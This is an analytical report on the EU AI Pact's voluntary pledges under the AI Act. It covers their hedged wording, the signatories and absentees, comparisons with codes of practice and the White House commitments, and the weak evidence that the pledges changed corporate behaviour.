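# The EU AI Pact's voluntary pledges: do they change what companies do, or only how they look?

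## What is the AI Pact, and what does a company promise by signing?

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. It encourages organisations to prepare for the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, before its rules apply to them. Its best-known part is a set of non-binding pledges for companies. More than a hundred companies signed them on 25 September 2024, and more than 230 had signed by December 2025. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces part of the AI Act, runs the scheme and drafted the pledges.

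### A law with a long run-up

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet for facial recognition databases. The second level, high risk, covers uses that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams or helps a bank refuse a loan. The rules for chatbots and image generators mostly require transparency, and the great majority of AI systems are subject to few rules or none.

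Most of these duties fall on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of that part of the law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is therefore a provider and an employer that uses it is a deployer, though many large companies are both.

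The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of it applied then. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the original timetable. The bans and the general provisions applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT) from 2 August 2025. Most of the rest, including the high-risk rules for hiring and credit, was to apply from 2 August 2026, a date the EU has since moved to December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products had until August 2027. Part of the reason for the delay was that the authorities and testing bodies that check high-risk systems had to exist before companies could go through the checks.

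So an employer with CV-sorting software faced at least two years in which the law existed but its main duties did not yet apply. In a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles), legislators encouraged providers of high-risk systems to comply early and voluntarily. The Commission had already been working on a scheme for that purpose for more than a year.

### From a meeting with Google to a signing

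The idea goes back to 24 May 2023, when Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. Parliament and member states were still negotiating the AI Act, and ChatGPT was six months old. Breton announced afterwards that he and Pichai agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable", and that they would work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact. Liboreiro, in *'We can't afford to wait'*, reported that Breton also spoke to members of the European Parliament about giving people "some elements of protection" early, such as labelling. Liboreiro rightly cautioned that a voluntary pact would have limited reach. On the same day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Reuters that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though it later signed the pledges.

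In November 2023 the Commission opened a call for interest at the European AI Alliance Assembly, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) records. In the call, *AI Pact*, the Commission described the future pledges as "declarations of engagement", which companies would back with details of concrete actions they were taking or planning. It also offered "front-runners" a first-mover advantage. More than 550 organisations responded.

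The Commission had planned workshops on a first draft for June and July 2024. On 8 July, *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that more urgent matters had delayed the work until the autumn. The draft appeared sooner, on 22 July. Companies had until 21 August to comment, and a workshop followed on 4 September. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024), some 700 companies had shown interest by the start of August.

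Breton resigned on 16 September, nine days before the Commission announced the first signatories. He accused Commission president Ursula von der Leyen of pressing France to replace him, according to Liboreiro's *Breton quits as EU Commissioner, blames von der Leyen's 'questionable governance'*.

It is hard to tell how much the summer's consultation changed the pledges. The European Commission says on its page about the Pact that the final version reflects stakeholders' input, but it doesn't identify any change. Two law firms' summaries of the July draft differ. Privacy World, a blog of the firm Squire Patton Boggs, listed the same three core commitments that companies later signed, including one to map high-risk systems. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024) listed "compliance with the EU rulebook" instead of the mapping, and compliance would have been a far bigger promise. The summaries are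 too loose to show whether the softening phrases in the final text were already in the July draft or were added in response to companies' comments.

The AI Pact has two parts, which the Commission calls pillars. Pillar I is a network open to anyone interested, including companies, non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants. Members attend webinars on the AI Act and share experience, and the AI Office learns from them where organisations are struggling. Pillar II is the set of pledges, which only companies that provide or deploy AI systems sign. A company's announcement that it takes part in the AI Pact can therefore be true even if the company has pledged nothing.

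### The pledges

The text that the AI Office (2024) published in September runs to three pages. Every signatory makes three core commitments:

- to adopt an AI governance strategy, which should both foster the uptake of AI in the organisation and work towards compliance with the AI Act;
- to map, "to the extent feasible", the AI systems it provides or deploys in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk;
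- to promote awareness and AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks, among staff and others who handle AI systems on its behalf.

Half of the governance commitment is a promise to use more AI, which most signatories had commercial reasons to do anyway. The text does not specify what the governance strategy must contain or who in the company must approve it.

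The literacy commitment follows the law more closely. Its second half repeats Article 4 of the AI Act almost word for word, including the list of factors to consider (technical knowledge, experience, education, training, context of use), but signatories undertake only to "promote" AI literacy. The original article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, later brought the law closer to the pledge by reducing this duty to taking measures that support the development of AI literacy. The legislators judged the stricter version too heavy for smaller firms.

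Besides its core pledges, the Pact has seventeen optional ones, ten for developers and seven for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), more than half of the first signatories took on some of these.

Developers can pledge to identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, maintain the quality of training and testing data, log what a system does so that someone can trace it later, and make human oversight of high-risk systems possible. They can also pledge to explain a system's limits to deployers, tell people when they are interacting with a machine, and mark AI-generated content with watermarks or metadata. Another pledge is to give deployers the means to label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest.

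Deployers can promise to map risks to the fundamental rights of the people affected, to put humans in charge of high-risk systems, to apply those same labels, and to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Their other two pledges, the most concrete in the document, are to give people a clear explanation when an AI system has contributed to a decision that harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform workers and their representatives when bringing relevant AI systems into the workplace. A rejected job applicant would benefit from the explanation pledge, for example, while it is harder to name anyone outside the company who benefits directly from a governance strategy.

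### What the qualifiers do

Signatories agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, so a company that tries to meet them and fails has still kept its pledge.

The AI Office explains that the pledges say "meet or contribute to" because some organisations cannot fulfil a commitment themselves, given their place in the supply chain. An employer, for example, cannot build logging into software it has bought. But the wording covers every signatory and every pledge, even staff training, which any company can do itself.

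The mapping commitment and all seventeen optional pledges apply only "to the extent feasible", and only the company decides what is feasible and at what cost. The optional pledges also apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations", and many cover only "relevant AI systems", so the company also decides what is relevant.

Signatories have "the opportunity" to tell the public, "in general terms", how they intend to work towards their commitments. This is less specific than the details of concrete actions in the November 2023 call for interest. The Commission's page on the Pact still describes the pledges as containing concrete actions and a timeline for their adoption, but the common text has no company-specific actions and no deadlines for any of its commitments.

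Some of this hedging is defensible. In September 2024 the technical standards did not exist yet, so nobody knew exactly what the high-risk rules would demand in practice. A firm promise to meet unfinished requirements would have been reckless, and a careful legal department would probably have refused to sign it. This is a good reason to hedge pledges on data quality or risk management, but a weak one for literacy and governance, which a company could have promised without any qualifier.

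### An example: the employer with CV-sorting software

An employer might buy recruitment software that reads each CV, scores the applicant against the job description and shows the recruiter the top five. Annex III of the AI Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Employment* includes a very similar ranking tool among its worked examples. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the scores are a main input to the decision, even though recruiters may override the ranking. Tools that schedule interviews or merely organise CV data in a searchable database are exempt.

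To keep the mapping pledge, the employer has to find out which AI systems it uses, including features built into outside suppliers' software, and list those in high-risk areas. The CV ranker goes on the list. A cautious employer would also list the exempt database tool, since the pledge refers to systems deployed in high-risk "areas" and recruitment is one.

The employer does not have to do anything else. It need not check whether the scores disadvantage women or disabled applicants, tell applicants about the software, appoint anyone to supervise it, or show anyone the list.

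The pledge is hard to break. An employer that signed and then never looked at its systems would have broken it. But if the list omits the CV ranker because a subsidiary bought it without telling head office, a complete search may not have been feasible. If the employer looked at the ranker and wrongly concluded that it was exempt, it still made an effort, and it had little guidance. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems only on 19 May 2026. That was almost twenty months after the first companies signed. In practice, only inaction or bad faith would clearly breach the pledge, and an outsider could detect neither because the list stays inside the company.

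The legal duties are much more demanding. Once the rules in the European Commission's *Article 26* apply, the same employer must use the software according to its instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. It must monitor how the software performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities. The voluntary pledges cover some of these duties, such as human oversight, but none of the deployers' pledges covers keeping logs, suspending use or reporting incidents.

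The mapping is still useful, because an employer cannot comply with Article 26 for a system it does not know it has, and in a large organisation the search can take months. It is a reasonable first step, but the pledge covers nothing beyond it.

### What the pledges leave out

The pledges create no legal obligation, as the Commission states on its page about the Pact. Their text includes no penalties, audits or complaints procedure, and no grounds for removing a company from the list of signatories.

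A footnote excludes the requirements on general-purpose AI models from the pledges. The AI Office expected codes of practice to deal with most of those requirements, and wrote that signatories should not include them in their commitments. The exclusion is striking because ChatGPT and the models behind such chatbots had created the urgency for the Pact in May 2023, and the Commission again cited the spread of general-purpose AI as a reason to act in its call for interest that November. Sixteen months after Breton's meeting with Pichai, a company like Google could sign every pledge without promising anything about how it would meet the law's requirements for its most powerful models. But the pledges on watermarks, labels and telling people that they are talking to a machine do cover products built on those models, such as chatbots and image generators, and labelling was what Breton had mentioned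 in 2023.

The pledges also expire. Each runs from the day a company submits it until the relevant provisions of the AI Act apply. The AI literacy provisions applied from 2 February 2025, a little over four months after the signing, although national authorities were to begin enforcing them only in August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. A company that signed in the summer of 2025 was therefore promising its best efforts on literacy when the law already required it. An expiry date is logical in a scheme meant to bridge the gap until the law applies, but it means the pledges can bring parts of the law forward without adding to it.

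The pledges include one means of holding signatories to account, a report on the outcome twelve months after their commitments are published. The sentence providing for it is so badly worded that it is unclear whether the companies or the AI Office should do the reporting. The Commission later settled this by inviting companies to report publicly at an event on 15 December 2025. The text provides no template or indicators for the report and assigns nobody to check it. Earlier plans were more demanding. In May 2024 companies were to report on their progress regularly, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*, and in July Privacy World still listed "templates and monitoring schemes" among the AI Office's tasks under Pillar II.

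## Who signed, who stayed out, and what does that show?

The first list of signatories had 115 names according to Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, or 116 according to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the most prominent. DIGITIMES also named IBM, Samsung, Qualcomm, Mastercard, Booking.com and two smaller developers of AI models, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact* added SAP, Cisco, Salesforce and Snap.

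A Commission spokesperson expected the list of signatories to grow (Kroet, 2024), and it roughly doubled in fifteen months. More than 230 companies had signed by 15 December 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). They made up about 7% of the wider Pact's 3,265 members, though not every member is a company that could have signed.

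The Commission also wrote that new signatories were joining every week. If so, the pace soon dropped. In July 2026 the Commission's list had 250 names, at most twenty more than in December, or fewer than one a week. The number of separate businesses is slightly lower, because PwC appears twice, through two subsidiaries.

### Mostly technology companies

According to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, 63% of signatories come from the EU, 23% from the United States and 14% from elsewhere. Most are therefore European, although American companies feature in the headlines.

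Most of the Pact's signatories are technology companies. In the European Commission's breakdown, software companies account for 37% of signatories, IT services for 19%, and cloud and telecoms for 13%, or 69% together. Industry and energy account for another 12%, and banks, insurers, retailers and all other businesses for the remaining 19%. This is more lopsided than the Commission's earlier announcement of the first signatories, which described their sectors as diverse and mentioned healthcare, banking, cars and aircraft alongside IT and telecoms.

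The breakdown by role is similar. About 63% of signatories both provide and deploy AI systems, 14% only provide them and 18% only deploy them. The other 5% do neither, although the pledges are addressed to providers and deployers. More than three quarters of signatories therefore develop AI, and only about forty just use systems bought from others, like an employer that buys CV-sorting software. Hardly any companies like these have signed the Pact, though they probably have the most to learn about the AI Act, since few of them have specialists in AI regulation.

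### The absentees

Press reports in September 2024 paid as much attention to the companies that hadn't signed as to those that had. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, listed Apple, Meta, TikTok and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, noted that Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, was missing, and Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, noted the same of the social network X. ETCentric pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia and the music service Spotify were not on the list either.

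Only Meta explained why it had not signed. A spokesperson said the company welcomed harmonised EU rules and was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time", but did not rule out joining later. In the fuller statement Cuthbertson printed, Meta also warned that the EU could miss out on AI's potential for innovation.

Meta's reason for not signing is not very convincing. Any compliance programme begins with a governance strategy, a list of high-risk systems and staff training, so a company busy with compliance would already have been doing most of what the core pledges cover, and signing would have added little work. But if the work was the same either way, Meta's signature would also have added little for the public.

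None of this coverage quotes Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok or X giving a reason for not signing. Bustamante called X, Meta and Apple "sceptical" about the EU's AI laws, but that was her description rather than the companies' own. TechCrunch, cited by ETCentric, noted that Mistral had been among the AI Act's fiercest critics. That may help explain why Mistral stayed out, but OpenAI signed even though it had talked of leaving Europe over the same law.

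Some reporting made staying out of the Pact look worse than it was. Bustamante wrote that the Pact would require signatories to prohibit certain biometric systems and respect copyright in their training data, but the pledges contain neither commitment. The biometric bans are part of the AI Act and apply to X and Apple as much as to Google. Morucci thought the giants' absence did "not bode well" for European standards. This also confuses the Pact with the law.

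The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, urged all companies to sign, but added that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions". He predicted that more would sign in time. Many did, but Meta, Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok, X, Nvidia and Spotify were still not among the signatories in July 2026. Almost two years earlier, Meta had not ruled out signing.

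### A comparison with the Code of Practice

If signing the Pact separated companies that take the AI Act seriously from those that do not, the same companies should also sign when the EU asks for something more demanding. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides a rough test. This voluntary code is for makers of general-purpose AI models, which the pledges exclude, and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

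Euronews (2025) counted 26 initial signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, TechInformed reported, criticised the rest for "overreach".

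In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral. It separately listed xAI, which had signed just one chapter. Only nine of the 21 full signatories had also signed the Pact.

A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, followed in 2026. Meta did sign this one, five days before the corresponding duties became binding, according to PPC Land. Amazon, a Pact signatory from the first day, was not on the European Commission's list for this code on 18 November 2026.

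| Company | AI Pact pledges (July 2026) | Code of Practice (September 2026) | Labelling code (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Anthropic, Mistral | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not listed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Not listed | One chapter only | Not listed |
| Apple, TikTok | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

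Anthropic and Mistral are the clearest evidence that the Pact's 2024 list did not reliably predict which AI developers would cooperate with the EU. Companies' attitudes to the law did not reliably predict this either. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* noted that Mistral was one of several European companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, yet Mistral signed the Code.

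The comparison is limited because signing the Code differs from signing the Pact. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 to every company that makes such models, whether or not it signed the Code, as Euronews noted about Meta at the time. A company can choose how to show that it meets those duties, and the Code is the route that the Commission has approved in advance.

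According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Other companies have to report what they do instead and explain why it is sufficient, for instance by comparing their measures one by one with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that opts out of a chapter, as xAI did with two, loses the benefit for that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

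The pressure has since become more concrete. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects these companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in some other way.

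A company may sign the Code only to avoid the extra paperwork and closer scrutiny that come with staying out. The Pact gives companies no such reason to sign, because it neither lightens supervision for signatories nor requires other companies to prove anything extra. This could explain why Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code but not the Pact, though neither company has said so. They don't refuse on principle to sign pledges without legal force. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron, in November 2026. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement, which is also the usual complaint about the Pact.

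### Who benefits from being on the list?

A signature can separate committed companies from others only if signing is harder for the uncommitted. The Pact's pledges are hard to break and nobody checks them, so signing is easy for any company, whether it has no plans or a large compliance department.

The public list of signatories gives only names, in roughly alphabetical order, and doesn't show who took on optional pledges. A customer who looks up a supplier can't see whether it promised to label deepfakes and explain its decisions or made only the three core commitments.

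Some companies gain more from signing than others. A start-up may gain a good deal from appearing next to a household name like Microsoft, which gains little in return. Companies that sell AI to other businesses have a further reason to sign, because their customers will have duties under the AI Act and will want suppliers who understand it. More than three quarters of signatories develop AI, so many of them probably sell it to other businesses.

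For some signatories, the AI Act is a source of business. PwC sells auditing and consulting, and Tata Consultancy Services advises companies on technology. Their clients need help with new regulation, and a place on a Commission list is a modest credential for an adviser. A company can therefore have a good reason to sign without intending to change anything. A pledge with a commercial motive can still be sincere, and an adviser that maps its own AI systems first will probably give better advice.

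### Companies that selected themselves

Nobody assigned companies to the Pact. They volunteered, and this makes the list hard to interpret.

The companies that signed may already have been preparing. The Commission's description of the scheme suggests this, since it addresses "front-runners and ambitious participants" and lets companies pledge actions that are "planned or underway". OpenAI said at the signing that the Pact's focus on AI literacy, deployment and governance matched its existing mission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google among over 100 companies*. A company that signs because a pledge fits what it already does is unlikely to change much afterwards.

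The other possibility is that signing led companies to start preparing when they would otherwise have waited. With the main duties still almost two years away, a compliance officer might have struggled to get money for an inventory of AI systems. A public promise to the Commission, with an invitation to report on it a year later, gives that officer an argument for the funding. The effect should be strongest in smaller companies and in those that only use AI, where nobody had been working on the AI Act. The list includes many small companies, and about half of the signatories joined after the first day, when signing brought less publicity. Both facts fit this account but don't confirm it, since a company that signed late may also have been preparing for months.

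Suppose two employers use the same CV-sorting software. The first began listing its AI systems in the spring of 2024 and signed the Pact in September because that work was already under way. The second had no plans to make a list, signed because its chief executive liked the idea, and then had to start one. A year later, both could truthfully tell the Commission that they had mapped their high-risk systems. Their reports would look identical, even though the pledge changed only what the second employer did.

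To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and what similar companies that never signed did over the same period. The second comparison matters because the AI Act was going to apply to companies whether or not they signed. An insurer outside the Pact also had to train its staff from February 2025, so training at an insurer that signed may be due more to the law than to the pledge.

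For the large technology companies, prior preparation is the more likely explanation. They had followed the AI Act through years of negotiation, they have the lawyers to deal with it, and the core pledges are less demanding than the legal obligations they were going to face. The explanation is less clear for the forty or so signatories that only deploy AI. If the Pact changed behaviour anywhere, it was most likely among these companies, which received almost no press attention.

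## Did the pledges change what companies did?

The Commission marked the Pact's first year with an event in Brussels on 15 December 2025 and a short published account of the results. By then, the AI Office had received 105 reports from signatories. The Commission said that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments, and that more than half had gone further, for example by reinforcing human oversight. It singled out AI literacy, where companies had run awareness campaigns, tailored training to their staff and written guidelines for everyday use.

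The evidence that the pledges changed anything is weak. The Commission did not publish how many companies had finished mapping their high-risk systems or adopted a governance strategy, and outsiders can check very little else about what companies did.

Signatories also reported difficulty making people inside and outside the company aware of the AI Act, balancing innovation with compliance, and understanding how the Act interacts with other laws. They wanted standards and guidance sooner, and they worried about how the rules would treat future AI technologies. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026), an account of the event by an employee of the signatory Jus Mundi, also mentions pressure from the timelines. These complaints are plausible because the standards were late, but companies that want lighter rules also have a reason to stress them.

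### How many signatories reported?

The 105 reports amount to about 46% of the 230 signatories, but many signatories did not owe one yet because a company's report is due twelve months after it joins. HCLTech (2025), an Indian technology company, announced its signature in May 2025, so it had until May 2026 to report.

105 reports would be a response rate of 91% if only the 115 companies on the first list are counted. The correct rate depends on how many companies had joined by mid-December 2024, which the Commission has not published. If thirty more joined that autumn, for example, the rate would be 72%, which would still be respectable for a scheme without penalties. The rate can't be higher than 91% unless some of the first signatories left, so at least ten reports were probably overdue. The Commission's page on the Pact gives no later count.

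The claim about all signatories is harder to explain. About 125 of them had not reported, and some had probably signed only recently, since the list was still growing. The Commission did not say how it knew what these companies had done. It may have asked them when they signed, or counted signing itself as the start of a process.

A pledge to start a process is also easy to keep. An employer with CV-sorting software has started mapping its AI systems once someone in the legal department has opened a spreadsheet and emailed the other departments, but the CV-sorting software may still be missing from the list a year later.

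At the first signing, the European Commission (2024) said that more than half of the companies had made optional pledges, such as human oversight, risk mitigation and labelling AI-generated content. In an article of December 2025, it gave the same proportion and almost the same examples, but described them as measures that companies had taken on beyond their commitments. On a separate page about signatories' achievements, it illustrated the figure with different activities, namely sharing good training practices, helping start-ups, and adapting procedures built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company could do all of these without improving human oversight of any system. The Commission may simply have counted the companies that had chosen optional pledges, in which case the figure doesn't show what they did afterwards.

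The companies' own reports could partly show whether the pledges changed what they did. The European Commission says the reports' main purpose is to offer "insights and transparency", but its page on the Pact has a video of testimonies and none of the reports. There is no sign that anyone outside the Commission has checked the reports, and the Commission has not described any check of its own.

### What companies have published themselves

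Atlassian, which makes the work-management tools Jira and Trello, is one signatory that published its report, *From Pledges to Practice*. The report covers the three core pledges and two optional ones, which are to inform deployers about the limits of Atlassian's systems and to tell users when they are interacting with AI.

Atlassian does most of the work through an internal questionnaire, the Responsible Technology Review. Teams must complete it for AI products, internal tools and third-party software before they can get access to the underlying AI models. Atlassian had carried out more than 175 of these reviews. If a review suggests that a project could count as high-risk, staff help the team change the project so that it no longer does. This process goes well beyond the mapping pledge, which requires only a list.

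Customers can see some of the other changes. Atlassian added a section to its usage policy that rules out high-risk uses of its AI products, and it replaced the notice "Powered by AI. Content quality may vary." with "Uses AI. Verify results." It also disclosed that when its software blocks a prohibited request, some users don't understand why and keep trying variations of it.

It is hard to credit the Pact with much of this. Atlassian published the principles behind its reviews in 2023, a year before it signed, and doesn't say how many reviews it had completed before September 2024. Atlassian (2025) wrote in a blog post that taking part had "prompted" it to look closely at its "ongoing" governance programmes. Atlassian's compliance page links the documents it has published since to both the Pact and the coming AI Act.

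The EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), a collection of fifteen training practices dated 31 January 2025, includes accounts from other signatories. The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica wrote that it registers its uses of AI and analyses the risks of each. It had found some high-risk cases and recommended measures such as human intervention, closer monitoring and better documentation before it put them into service. Mapping is supposed to lead to this kind of follow-up. Telefónica did not say when it started this work, but it had already held 193 follow-up meetings with its business areas. That is a lot for the four months since the signing, so the work had probably begun before it signed.

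The software company Collibra said its staff often do not realise that they are using AI, because suppliers add AI features to existing software without Collibra's knowledge. The employer with CV-sorting software could easily have the same problem. Collibra relies on employees to spot and report these features. It said training had improved its inventory of AI uses, but it still had work to do. Literacy training can therefore also help with mapping, at least in companies that buy most of their software.

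### What would have happened anyway?

The AI Act's literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), more than ten months before the anniversary event. The law therefore already required companies to act on literacy when the Commission described strong progress there.

Some of the training is older than the Pact. The AI Office's collection lists six practices as fully implemented, eight as partly rolled out and one as planned. Among the six, the insurer Generali's programme dates from 2019. The advertising company Criteo has run its machine learning courses since 2016, long before the Commission proposed the AI Act, with a break during the pandemic. Booking.com designed a course for its legal and public affairs teams as a test ahead of the Act, so it attributes the course to the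 law. Generali added a basic course on generative AI in 2024, but by then an insurer had many reasons besides the Pact to offer one.

The collection contains little evidence that the training worked. OpenSky Data Systems, an Irish IT company, reported 30% more participation in its AI training over a year and a 65% increase in the use of certain AI tools. These figures show that staff were interested but don't measure whether they became better at recognising risks. The Commission states that publishing these practices does not imply "endorsement or evaluation".

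The pledge to map high-risk AI systems would be a better test than the pledge on AI literacy, because the AI Act's high-risk rules did not apply in 2025 and still do not. If most signatories had finished mapping their systems by December 2025 and similar companies outside the Pact had not, the pledge would be a plausible cause of the difference. The Commission has published no figures that would allow this comparison.

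Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* provides a rough baseline for training. It reports that 31% of companies claim to have AI training programmes and 12% offer structured training with comprehensive coverage. The figures come from the public disclosures of 2,972 companies in eleven sectors, according to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*.

If every signatory trains its staff, signatories are far ahead of the companies in the UNESCO report. But the UNESCO report relies on what companies disclose publicly, while the Commission relies on what signatories told it. Signatories also chose to join, and most work in technology. A software company that volunteers for an EU scheme on AI would probably have trained its staff anyway.

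The Commission could make a fairer comparison by using signatories' own information to set the first signatories against those that joined in the summer of 2025. The later signatories also volunteered, but they had made no pledge before then. If the first signatories had mapped more of their systems by that summer than the later ones had, this would be some evidence that the pledge had an effect. It would not be proof, since the companies that joined first may have been keener, but it would be much more informative than a count of reports.

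### How could a non-binding pledge work?

A pledge without legal force can still change what a company does, for example by helping compliance staff get money and cooperation inside the company. Atlassian's comment that the Pact prompted it to examine its programmes fits this only weakly, because the programmes already existed. Neither Atlassian nor Telefónica mentions a budget or job that resulted from the pledge.

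There is somewhat more evidence that companies learned from each other. According to the Commission, many signatories widened their activities or moved faster than planned, often after exchanges with their peers. Lam also reported that larger companies had shared expertise and tools with smaller ones. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* now offers more than 40 examples, up from fifteen, and seven webinars drew over 36,000 views. But these benefits come more from the Pact's open network than from its pledges. A company can get them without pledging anything, and anyone can read the repository or watch a webinar.

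A public promise can also expose a company to outside pressure. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) describes a coalition of investors that pressed 44 technology companies on ethical AI between 2022 and 2024. Nineteen of the companies published new AI principles in that period, though some might have done so anyway. The coalition decided that publishing principles was not enough and began to focus on how companies implement them. Investors can also question a company directly about its plans, but customers and journalists have less information about Pact signatories because the public list leaves out their optional pledges.

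The approaching AI Act is the simplest explanation for much of the work. Booking.com and Atlassian both mention it. Lam's account of the event supports this explanation indirectly, because companies reported relying on their GDPR, privacy and cybersecurity teams. The GDPR is a binding law with heavy fines that had left many companies with staff who knew how to document systems and assess risks. The pledges' most likely effect was to help some signatories organise this work and do it sooner. No published account shows a company that would have done nothing without them.

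### Evidence from the White House pledges

Researchers have studied a comparable scheme in the United States more closely. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and marking AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the sixteen companies had kept them.

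The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team decided the rest.

The average score was 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Companies did worst at securing model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a trained model, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. One passage in the paper gives that average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

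These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Some scores are probably too high. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many companies scored well on watermarking audio and images only because they make no models that generate either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it partners with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

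A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better.

Nine of the sixteen companies also signed the AI Pact. Their scores average 58%, compared with 46% for the other seven (51% without Apple). The Pact is very unlikely to explain this gap, because the study's evidence collection ended about three months after the first companies signed.

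The results apply only partly to the Pact. The White House commitments focused on the most powerful models, and the Pact's pledges exclude the legal requirements for those models. Pact signatories also had more reason to follow through, because a binding law was coming. But in both cases it is hard to prove that a promise made a difference. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, for instance six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. The Pact asks companies for reports, which the White House scheme did not, but each company decides whether to make its reports public.

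On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a new voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to introduce internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board is to evaluate the auditors' findings.

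Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law, but no binding federal law backs them now. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted this with the EU, where breaking the rules can cost these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

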